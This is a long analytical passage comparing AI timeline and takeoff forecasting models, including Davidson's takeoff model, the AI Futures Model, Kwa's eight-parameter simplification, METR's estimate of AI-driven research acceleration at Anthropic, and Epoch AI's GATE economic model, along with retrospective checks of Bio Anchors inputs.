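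A second criticism is of one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. This is true in the model if only the gap changes, because a wider gap means that moderately capable AI arrives earlier and has longer to help with research. In reality, whatever makes the gap wide may also make AI less helpful. For example, if some tasks are harder to automate because they depend on human context, AI may also be a poor substitute for people in research. Full automation arrives later in the model if the gap is widened to seven orders of magnitude, AI is made a poorer substitute for people, and AI can no longer make up for less training by thinking longer. The conclusion therefore depends on how the width of the gap correlates with AI's usefulness in research, which the panels would have to estimate together.

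Davidson acknowledged that the model also omits training data, sudden jumps in capability and delays in using AI. He used his judgment to adjust for some of these omissions. In the simulations, 80% of takeoffs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years, while his own range was 0.3 to 20 years. The requirement of 10^36 FLOP still depends on comparisons with biology.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, released a new model in December 2025 that replaces the biological comparison with METR's time horizons. It has three stages:

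1. **Coding.** The time horizon for software tasks grows with effective compute, and AI does a growing share of the programming in AI research. Researchers can then run experiments sooner, which improves algorithms and raises effective compute further, although the supply of compute for experiments limits the gain. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a leading project's entire programming staff.
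2. **Research judgment.** AI gets better at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, which the modelers call research taste. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all the research on algorithms.
3. **Acceleration.** AI improves itself without human researchers. Better judgment makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas also become harder to find.

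Progress in the third stage could speed up or slow down. If research judgment were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, but less time than the last in 38% of simulations. Growth in compute adds to progress in either case.

Researchers can measure time horizons on current systems, but forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon is enough. For the project's earlier model, Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years. Lifland's figure is about 80 times Jurkovic's, or 6.3 doublings. This difference alone would put their forecasts 3.7 years apart if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 2.1 years apart if it doubles every four.

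Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, in which case the horizon would grow faster and faster. In a February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that changing this one parameter could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

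Research judgment is harder still to measure. The modelers estimated how quickly it would improve by looking at how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. They said openly that many of the parameters were intuitive guesses, and they adjusted the results as well. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2030. (The project has since brought its forecasts forward.)

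### What titotal found in the earlier model

The new model followed detailed criticism of the one behind *AI 2027*. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined its code in mid-2025 and objected most strongly to a curve that the forecasters gave about a 40% chance. The time horizon on this curve starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

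**4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months**

The time horizon on this curve therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. The horizon a superhuman coder needs looks like a separate component, but it hardly matters here. The forecasters had included no uncertainty about the 10%, although it largely determined the date.

titotal also ran the model backward to 2022. The results implied that AI had already made research more than 60% faster since then, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The forecasters had set the current speedup correctly but had not checked what the equation implied about the past. In another part of the model, the written explanation fitted a curve to scores on a research test, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen separately.

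No one could have determined the curve's shape from the data. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that both matched them almost equally well. By 2030, one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one.

Lifland accepted several of these points and added uncertainty about the rate of acceleration. The December model went further. With his median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The modelers divide the delay roughly as follows:

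| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research on algorithms needs compute as well as labor | 1 year |

The two-year change came partly from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, doubling research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In the new one, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, a single doubling of effort raises the growth rate only until harder problems slow it down. If β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, is 0.5, algorithms eventually become four times as efficient as they would have been without the doubling, but then improve at their original rate.

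The modelers wrote that these improvements had changed their views more than new evidence had. Specialists who supplied better numbers for the old model would not have changed its equations, so a modular forecast also needs someone to check the equations. Some of titotal's concerns still apply, because the new model can include accelerating time horizons. After a quick look at the new model, titotal said it still needed a stronger test against real data.

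### A model with 8 parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa's simplification has 8 and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It drops time horizons and research judgment and follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, *f*. Two equations form the loop:

**growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β**

**f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)**

*S* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is human research labor and *C* is compute. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining share, 1 − *f*, so each remaining task gets more labor. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and compute contribute, and β has the same role as before. In the second equation, *E* is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the research, and *v* determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The automated share, *f*, approaches 100% but never reaches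 it.

Kwa chose ranges for the parameters from other models and by asking around. Kwa assumed that in January 2026, AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks, algorithms were improving 5-fold a year, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Kwa also assumed that raising automation from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. The model's median date for 99% automation is late 2032, though another passage in the note gives mid-2032. The date is most sensitive to β and *v*.

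This model has no explicit capability threshold, but the amount of effective compute needed for near-full automation is still uncertain. Under the second equation, going from the January 2026 level of automation to 99% takes between 3 and 10.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, depending on where automation started and how fast it rises. That range is about as wide as Davidson's. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, the increase would take between 2.7 and 9.3 years.

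In the middle of Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of tasks makes algorithms improve only about 2.5 times as fast as they would with no automation and the same compute, so the feedback is weak relative to the share of tasks automated. People can put 100 times as much labor into each remaining task, but α, the exponent on labor, is about 0.2, and 100^0.2 is about 2.5. Much of the remaining growth in research comes from additional compute.

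### What the extra components add

An extra 25 parameters seem to add little to a forecast of when AI takes over most AI research. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and both models put heavy automation in the early 2030s. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because Kwa based the simple model on the larger one and used a similar path for compute after 2030. The two models also forecast slightly different milestones. There is little record to test either model against, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

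The extra components matter more for forecasting what happens after coding is automated. The simple model has no separate variable for research judgment, so it cannot show what would happen if AI became much better than people at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model can, and it links the speed of later progress to when coding is automated. In 17% of all its simulations, the later speedup is at least as strong as in the old *AI 2027* model. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If one panel forecast dates and another separately forecast later acceleration, they would miss this connection.

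The simple model draws its starting values independently, which may make its range of dates too narrow. Someone who thinks AI was doing only 25% of research in January 2026 may also think that improvements in AI lead to automation slowly. Both beliefs imply a later date, but independent draws rarely pair extreme values of both. Adding a correlation would be more useful than restoring many of the parameters Kwa removed.

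### Measuring the speedup

Researchers can now compare the feedback component with data. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing.

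The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less specialized for such tests.

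METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

That is hard to reconcile with Kwa's simple model. With α at 0.2, AI would have to automate about 95% of research tasks to make algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast. Even with α at 0.35, the top of the range, it would have to automate about 81%. Kwa's range for January was 25% to 50%, and the model does not imply such a large rise by October. AI may be helping in ways the model leaves out, such as improving researchers' choice of experiments, or the test scores may overstate the acceleration. The comparison is rough, since progress on an index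 of tests need not match progress in algorithmic efficiency, but it suggests the simple model's assumptions about feedback may be too conservative.

Other measures are further from the quantity a forecast needs. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if the calculation is right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because experiments still need compute.

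OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run trained models (inference).

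Putting 46% into Kwa's equations as the share of research that AI has automated would be a mistake, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the ones that agents would fail. Variation between kinds of work also affects the speedup. In a hypothetical project with equal amounts of monitoring and inference coding, AI does 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If people can move freely between the two, they have 48% of the original work left and can finish about 2.1 times as fast. If only the inference programmers can do their work, they still have 75% of it left, and the project finishes only 1.3 times as fast.

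OpenAI made a similar point in September, in its earlier *Research acceleration* report. It said its agents could now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

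### When the specialists work for the companies

The people who know most about this component work at a few AI companies, and much of their evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. An outside panel therefore has METR's conclusion but cannot redo most of the analysis. This breaks the condition that each piece of evidence should be either common knowledge or available to the panel responsible for it.

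In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a speedup above 2 was plausible, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible for a forecast, but it can matter for a company's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

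Asking employees how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measurement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Access to secret data does not remove the uncertainty either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

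A panel made up only of insiders would be hard to check, and one made up only of outsiders would lack the best data. It makes more sense to divide the component by the kind of evidence each group has:

| Quantity | Who could estimate it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work AI can do at each time horizon | Company researchers, with an outside evaluator checking the data | Random samples of all research tasks, including those nobody gives to AI |
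| How much faster research goes when AI does that share | Economists and research managers | Trials that give some teams more AI or more compute than others |
| How quickly new ideas become harder to find | The algorithms panel | Long records of research effort and efficiency |
| How investment responds to better AI | The compute panel | Company accounts and orders for chips |

Each group should report a curve or a range of parameters, and one team should run the loop. The outside evaluator could publish a range for the current speedup even if the underlying data must stay private. Panels at several companies would be better than a panel at just one, since Anthropic's experience may not apply elsewhere.

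The team that runs the loop must also count AI's help only once. Suppose algorithms would improve 2.5-fold a year without AI, and AI makes research twice as fast, which raises the rate to 6.25-fold. If the algorithms panel extrapolates the recent 6.25-fold trend and the team then doubles the speed of research again, the forecast has algorithms improving 39-fold a year. To avoid this, the panel can estimate the rate without AI's help, or the team can set the speedup to 1 for the period the panel measured and count only later increases.

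## Joining AI development to a model of the economy

Capable AI can affect its own development through the economy as well as through research. It raises output, and part of the extra output can pay for more chips and researchers. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity is easy to follow because it leaves out this feedback loop. Epoch AI included the loop in GATE, a model it released in 2025.

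### Acemoglu's product

Acemoglu's calculation has two main inputs, with each task counted in proportion to its economic value:

**productivity gain = share of tasks that firms automate × average cost saving on those tasks**

His task share is 4.6% (23% of the 20% of tasks that AI can help with). At that share, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over ten years, implies an average cost saving of about 15%.

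Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year requires a product almost ten times as large as Acemoglu's. If only the task share changed, firms would have to automate about 45% of all tasks within a decade. But roughly doubling each of Acemoglu's three inputs would have the same effect. For example, with invented values, if AI can help with 40% of tasks, firms automate half of those, and the average saving is 34%, the gain is 6.8% over ten years.

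Both estimates are forecasts from 2024, and their most outdated input is probably the share of tasks that AI can help with, since agents such as OpenAI's now complete many research tasks that would take a person hours. But even if AI could help with every task, Acemoglu's estimate would rise only fivefold, to 0.35 points a year, if nothing else changed. For a larger effect, firms would have to automate more of the tasks AI can do, or save more on those they automate. Better and cheaper AI probably increases both the share they automate and the savings, but tests of AI's abilities don't measure either.

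### How GATE works

GATE has three modules and an investment decision that connects them. The linking variables are:

| Linking variable | Meaning | Produced by | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Computation available each year, adjusted for better algorithms | Development module | Automation module |
| Largest training run | All effective compute spent on training so far | Development module | Automation module |
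| Automated share | Share of all work tasks that AI can do | Automation module | Growth module |
| Digital workers | Number of human workers that AI could replace on each task | Automation module | Growth module |
| Output | World production in a year | Growth module | Investment decision |
| AI investment | Spending on chips, chip research and software research | Investment decision | Development module |

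The development module turns money into effective compute. Hardware efficiency is the amount of computation per year that a dollar of chips provides. Software efficiency, *S*, is the gain from better algorithms since the start of 2025. Both improve by the same kind of rule, shown here for software:

**growth rate of S = θ × (research spending)^λ / S^φ × (share of the distance to the limit that remains)**

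The exponent λ measures how much additional spending helps, φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and θ makes the starting growth rate match an observed one. The last term depends on the distance to the limit, measured in logarithms. Epoch AI's documentation gives the limit on *S* as 10,000, so this term falls to one half once algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025.

Effective compute is the capacity of the world's AI chips multiplied by *S*. Better software improves every chip immediately, while better hardware improves only the chips that people buy afterward. Chips lose 30% of their capacity each year, and expanding the stock quickly is expensive. If *x* is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of existing capacity, the default settings imply:

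**cost relative to the normal price = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x**

Expanding capacity by half costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price.

The automation module converts the largest training run into a share of tasks. Between a lower threshold, at which AI starts to automate new tasks, and an upper threshold, at which it can do everything, the relation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

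**automated share = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C_low) / (log C_high − log C_low)**

*C* is the largest training run, adjusted upward because AI can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. A hundredfold increase in running time counts as a tenfold increase in training, and the total adjustment is capped at 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. By default, *C_high* is 10^36.5 FLOP and *C_low* works out at about 10^30.6, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 15 percentage points to the automated share. The distance between these thresholds corresponds to the gap in Davidson's takeoff model.

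Running AI also takes compute. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person, which rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The 10^28 FLOP a year available at the start of the simulation could therefore supply ten trillion workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI were already trained to do it. If the largest training run is a tenth of what a task properly requires, running AI on that task takes 100 times as much compute.

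The growth module adds human and digital workers together on each task that AI can do, and counts only humans on the rest. It then combines the tasks and adds capital:

**combined labor = [average over all tasks of (labor on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

**output = A × (combined labor)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35**

*A* is a constant. The parameter ρ determines how well plentiful labor on one task makes up for scarce labor on another. At its default value of −0.65, plentiful labor on one task is a poor substitute for labor on another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

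The equations imply a ceiling on output at each level of automation. The table compares an economy with unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks to one with the same capital and no AI.

| Automated share | Output if workers cannot change tasks | Output if workers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 14 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 140 times |

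With Acemoglu's task share of 4.6% and workers who can move freely between tasks, the gain is at most about 8%, more than ten times his estimate of 0.7%. The two approaches would therefore give very different results even if firms automated the same tasks in both, because AI saves about 15% of the cost of a task in Acemoglu's formula, while AI labor in GATE can become almost free.

An imaginary planner makes the investment decisions for the whole world. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximize the total benefit a typical household gets from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. By default, the planner knows exactly how compute will translate into automation.

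Because no formula gives the best plan, a computer starts with a guess and improves it step by step, adjusting 800 numbers (five free choices a year for 160 years). Epoch AI warns that this search can go wrong for some settings, and suggests changing a parameter slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

### Growth under the default settings

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default simulation, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year only once it can do roughly 50% to 70%. The model's forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, which Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, consider extremely unlikely.

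The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. That is about 125 times the $200 billion that *GATE* gives as actual spending on compute. The planner invests this much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of that work.

Automation begins surprisingly early in the model. Epoch AI set the lower threshold at about the level training compute would reach after ten years of normal growth, partly because other researchers expected substantial automation within a decade. The threshold is 4.9 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025. But under the published equations, running AI for longer supplies 2.5 of these orders of magnitude immediately. The other 2.4 are a factor of about 230, and the compute already available for running AI each year is 200 times the largest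 training run. If the planner put all of that compute into training, AI would almost reach the threshold in one year without any new chips.

This shows what can go wrong with a linking variable. The forecast that substantial automation might take ten years presumably allowed for how quickly companies and researchers can act. Once the modelers have converted that forecast into FLOP, a planner who can redirect the world's chips overnight reaches the required total in little more than one year.

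Three optional additions make the model more conservative. One, called a research wedge, reduces the return on research spending because companies do not capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents workers from changing tasks when AI takes over their own.

The research wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, perhaps because the planner can still spend heavily on chips. Adding uncertainty lowers investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three additions, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this rate with the fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century. That rate is far above the 3.3% a year that the median economist in a survey expected for the US under rapid AI progress, though the survey covered only the years to 2030.

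The 12% figure is weaker evidence about investor uncertainty than it seems. In this simulation, the planner gives a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do everything. Once AI passes 30%, the planner becomes certain of full automation, so no uncertainty remains at 40%, although earlier caution has left the economy with fewer chips. The true limit is also always the highest one the planner thought possible, so the simulations never cover the case where investors hope for full automation and AI stops short of it.

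Growth at 40% automation also depends on how quickly AI reached that level. If workers cannot change tasks, going from 30% to 40% raises the ceiling on output by 17%. If capital stays the same, that is enough for little more than a year of growth at 12%. An economy that took five years to go from 30% to 40% would grow much more slowly at 40%.

### Where the default numbers came from

GATE's six core contributors, among them the economist Andrei Potlogea, took most of the model's numbers from published research and used their judgment where they found none. Several economists commented on the model, but none took responsibility for a component.

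| Input | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's Bio Anchors report |
| Compute to match a person on the hardest task | 10^24 FLOP a year | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, raised by one to two orders of magnitude |
| Compute to match a person on the easiest task | 10^15 FLOP a year | A 1994 neural network that read characters |
| Starting growth in software efficiency | 70% a year | Studies of image and language models, adjusted downward |
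| Effect of additional research spending (λ) | 0.14 | Mainly data on Stockfish, a chess program |
| Cost of expanding the chip supply quickly | Fourth power | Judgment that chips are harder to scale than ordinary capital |
| How well tasks substitute for one another (ρ) | −0.65 | A review of estimates for the US economy |

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the thresholds for automation and the returns to research usually matter most. These are also among the inputs with the weakest evidence. The upper threshold comes from the biological comparisons that Yudkowsky criticized. The model uses Stockfish to estimate returns for chip research as well as for software.

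Epoch AI's assumed rate of software progress may already be out of date. It chose a doubling time of about 16 months because it assumed that progress toward automating all work would be slower than progress on particular tests. Ho has since estimated a gain of about tenfold a year. At that rate, algorithms would reach the default limit, a 10,000-fold gain, in four years. Anyone who updated the rate would therefore also have to reconsider the limit. The documentation gives a plausible range for it of 100 to 10^12.

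The value of ρ comes from a review of how easily capital substitutes for labor in the US economy, but in GATE it represents how easily one kind of work substitutes for another. The review also gives a wide range of values. If AI labor is unlimited on 40% of tasks and workers move freely, output can rise to 1.8 times its original level at one end of the range and about 13 times at the other. Potlogea and Ho report that the model usually produces a large acceleration even with much stronger bottlenecks, so a different value of ρ may not remove the acceleration, though it would probably change its size and timing.

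### What the reviewers thought

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended publication. Golub praised its distinction between hardware advances, which improve only new chips, and software advances, which improve all chips, and approved of its serious treatment of physical limits and human bottlenecks. Golub's main criticism was that the model holds ρ fixed. An AI system that does routine work for an experienced lawyer makes the lawyer more valuable, but a better system might replace the lawyer or take over as manager. Golub thought that allowing for such changes could alter the model's main predictions.

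Golub also asked for the model to include taxes, subsidies and the external costs of AI. With its research wedge, Epoch AI assumes that companies invest too little because others share the benefits. But companies also ignore some of the risks they create, and may overinvest in a race to dominate the market, so the correction could be for either too little or too much investment.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were more skeptical. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), both put the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell tested the growth figure with a rough calculation in the style of Acemoglu's. AI might be able to automate about a quarter of work without new equipment, and it would have to take over all of that quarter by 2027 to bring growth close to 20%.

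Benzell and Fradkin objected most to the link between compute and automation, which they thought the paper assumed without much justification. They mistakenly described this link as an S-shaped curve, but their objection also applies to its actual shape. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic threshold that the website allows, GATE still projected that world growth would reach 10% in 2030. A user who doubts that AI will cause rapid growth cannot easily represent that view in GATE.

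They also pointed out that a single value of ρ treats every pair of tasks alike. Trimming a hedge and pouring a latte may substitute for each other fairly well, while washing hair and cutting it are needed together. Benzell argued that a minority of closely linked tasks would hold back the economy, and advised users to choose a more negative ρ than the average pair of tasks would suggest. Fradkin still valued the model as a way for technologists and economists to state their assumptions to each other.

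Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper as an AI forecaster and not as an economist, thought GATE was too slow. The model leaves out AI that works much faster or better than people, and does not separate the compute used for research experiments from other uses. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median. (Greenblatt had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper.)

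Potlogea and Ho are wrong to take criticism of GATE from both directions as a reason to be moderately confident that AI will accelerate growth, because the critics were mostly discussing different parts of the model. Benzell and Fradkin doubted that the economy could change so much within two years, and Greenblatt doubted the model's treatment of AI that surpasses people. They could all be right, in which case the growth GATE projects is too fast at the beginning and too slow at the end.

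### Results near full automation

Epoch AI warns that GATE will probably make poor predictions near and after full automation. In the model, the main reason to train AI is to increase the share of tasks it can do, so training stops when that share reaches 100%. In reality, AI might then do valuable work that no person can do. The model also leaves out growth in general productivity, so AI never invents a better medicine or a more efficient factory. Including this would raise growth, but the modelers found that it often led to unlimited consumption, which their method could not handle.

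The warning affects one of the model's most important claims. With all three cautious additions, Potlogea and Ho still find growth above 30% a year, but only around the point where AI can do every task, which is where Epoch AI trusts the model least. The 12% growth at 40% automation is better evidence for a large acceleration because it comes from the part of the simulation the model was designed for.

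Epoch AI also says that GATE's outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. They are more useful for understanding how the parts might interact than for predicting a growth rate. The GATE announcement likewise advised readers to treat the results as qualitative.

### Which interactions the model can show

Joining the modules reveals some effects that separate panels would probably miss. A compute panel that extrapolated past spending would not consider how much investors might spend today to make automation arrive sooner. Panels on training and on economic effects might each count the same chips as available for their own purpose. In GATE, every FLOP used for training is unavailable for running digital workers, so faster progress in capability can reduce output in the meantime.

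But the modelers chose the direction of the main loop in advance. More output allows more investment, more investment produces more compute, and more compute automates more tasks until none are left. The simulation can estimate how strong this loop is, but with default beliefs it cannot show the loop failing, for example because some tasks need robots that take decades to build. According to the documentation, if AI can never do some tasks, the results are similar until it reaches that limit, as long as the share of tasks it can do is large enough, but users would have to supply that share.

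The investment decision is the easiest link to compare with reality, and the model matches reality poorly here. GATE's planner invests a quarter of world output when AI can do only 10% of tasks, while actual investors spent about 0.2%. Unlike the planner, actual investors face competitors, possible regulation and doubts about whether AI will work, and no single investor controls all the world's chips.

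A forecaster could keep the other modules and replace the planner. Benzell had suggested something close to this a year before the podcast, when he advised one of GATE's developers to let users set the saving rate. A panel of corporate finance specialists could estimate how much companies would invest in AI if it could do 10%, 20% or 40% of tasks. Running the model with those figures would show how much of the predicted growth comes from automation and how much from the planner's extraordinary spending.

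## Checking components against what happened

Bio Anchors dates from 2020 and Davidson's model from 2023, so enough time has passed to compare some of their inputs with later data. Nobody can score the arrival dates yet, because AI that can do all cognitive work has not arrived.

### How the inputs turned out

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Bio Anchors, Scott Alexander compared the forecast's components with what had happened. He relied on John Crox, who in 2025 had compared Davidson's inputs with newer figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and the price of computation would fall, so they largely foresaw the construction of giant data centers. They left out changes in the length of training runs, which also affect physical compute, but their big mistake was on algorithmic progress.

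| Yearly growth factor | Cotra and Davidson | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms. (The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. Both errors were in the same direction. Over five years, the difference between 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of more than 200.

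Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than had been measured for image classifiers, but using the measured rate would have removed only about a third of the error in her algorithms forecast. At that rate, the compute needed for training halves every 16 months, so efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The rest of the error came from the evidence, since the classifiers had to reach only a fairly easy level of accuracy.

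The later estimate is also uncertain. If the true rate were Gundlach's 1.6 times a year, Cotra and Davidson would have been nearly right about algorithms, and their larger error would be in physical compute. If it were Ho's 10 times, their error on algorithms would be far larger than Alexander says. Ho's figure includes better training data, so a fair grade depends on whether Cotra meant her rate to include that too.

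### Why Crox's figures differ from Alexander's

According to Crox's own post, effective compute grew by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with 2.5 in Davidson's model. Alexander's figures are 10.7 and 3.6.

The 2.5 figure comes from the initial settings of the interactive version of Davidson's model. In those settings, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of chips used in the largest training run grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%, so physical compute grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. Research inputs for software grow 18%, which the model converts into an efficiency gain of about 23%. Multiplying the two growth factors gives 2.3, and population growth and slowly improving hardware raise this to roughly 2.5.

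Alexander's 3.6 is meant to describe both Cotra's forecast and Davidson's, and it probably covers different years. Cotra forecast faster spending growth before 2025 than after, and her inputs for the later period also multiply to about 2.5.

The difference between 12 and 10.7 comes from physical compute. Crox uses growth of 4 to 5 times a year, while Alexander uses 3.6. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's numbers are inconsistent. Spending grew 2.6 times a year and chips became 35% more cost-effective each year, which implies that physical compute grew 3.5 times a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 4.6. Longer training runs might explain part of the gap. Over five years the gap compounds to a factor of almost four, so a compute panel that multiplies spending by cost-effectiveness should compare the product with the compute of actual training runs.

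The models were too slow on either set of figures, by a factor of three a year on Alexander's and nearly five on Crox's.

### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox then put new numbers into the model, making two changes both separately and together. The dates are for AI that could automate the whole economy.

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
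| New starting level of automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The "starting level" adjustment actually lowers the capability threshold. Crox assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and kept Davidson's view that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He estimated that those systems had used about 10^27 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36, a 5,000-fold reduction.

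There was little evidence for the 2.5% figure. METR had found that AI could match skilled people on research tasks lasting from half an hour to a few hours, but that finding does not give a share of all research. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to base on data.

The new growth rates alone bring the date forward by about 5 years and the new threshold alone by about 8, but together they bring it forward by 11 years, not 13. The shifts don't add up because the wait is roughly the gap divided by the growth rate, so each change multiplies the wait by a fraction. The original wait is 18 years, measured from the start of the simulation in 2022. The growth rates alone cut it to 72% of that, and the threshold alone cuts it to 56%. Multiplying the two gives 40%, or 7.2 years, which puts the date in early 2029, within a few months of the model's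 result.

The share attributed to each change therefore depends on the order. The growth rates account for 5 of the 11 years if they are changed first and only about 3 if they are changed second, so the lower threshold accounts for more of them in either order.

With only the growth rates corrected, Davidson's model gave a date of late 2034. Getting to 2030 or earlier also took a much lower threshold, which Crox chose by judgment. This undercuts Alexander's account of what went wrong. He writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting compute growth and algorithmic progress would have produced a forecast that looks prescient today.

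Entering even a measured growth rate into a model takes judgment. Davidson's model has no setting for algorithmic progress, because it calculates progress from research inputs and the returns to them. To get a threefold yearly gain, Crox raised the growth of inputs from 18% to 140% a year and left the returns at 1.25, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Keeping input growth at 18% would have required returns of about 6.6, far above what Epoch AI's research supports. The choice affects the rest of the simulation, because higher returns would also make AI's own research more productive.

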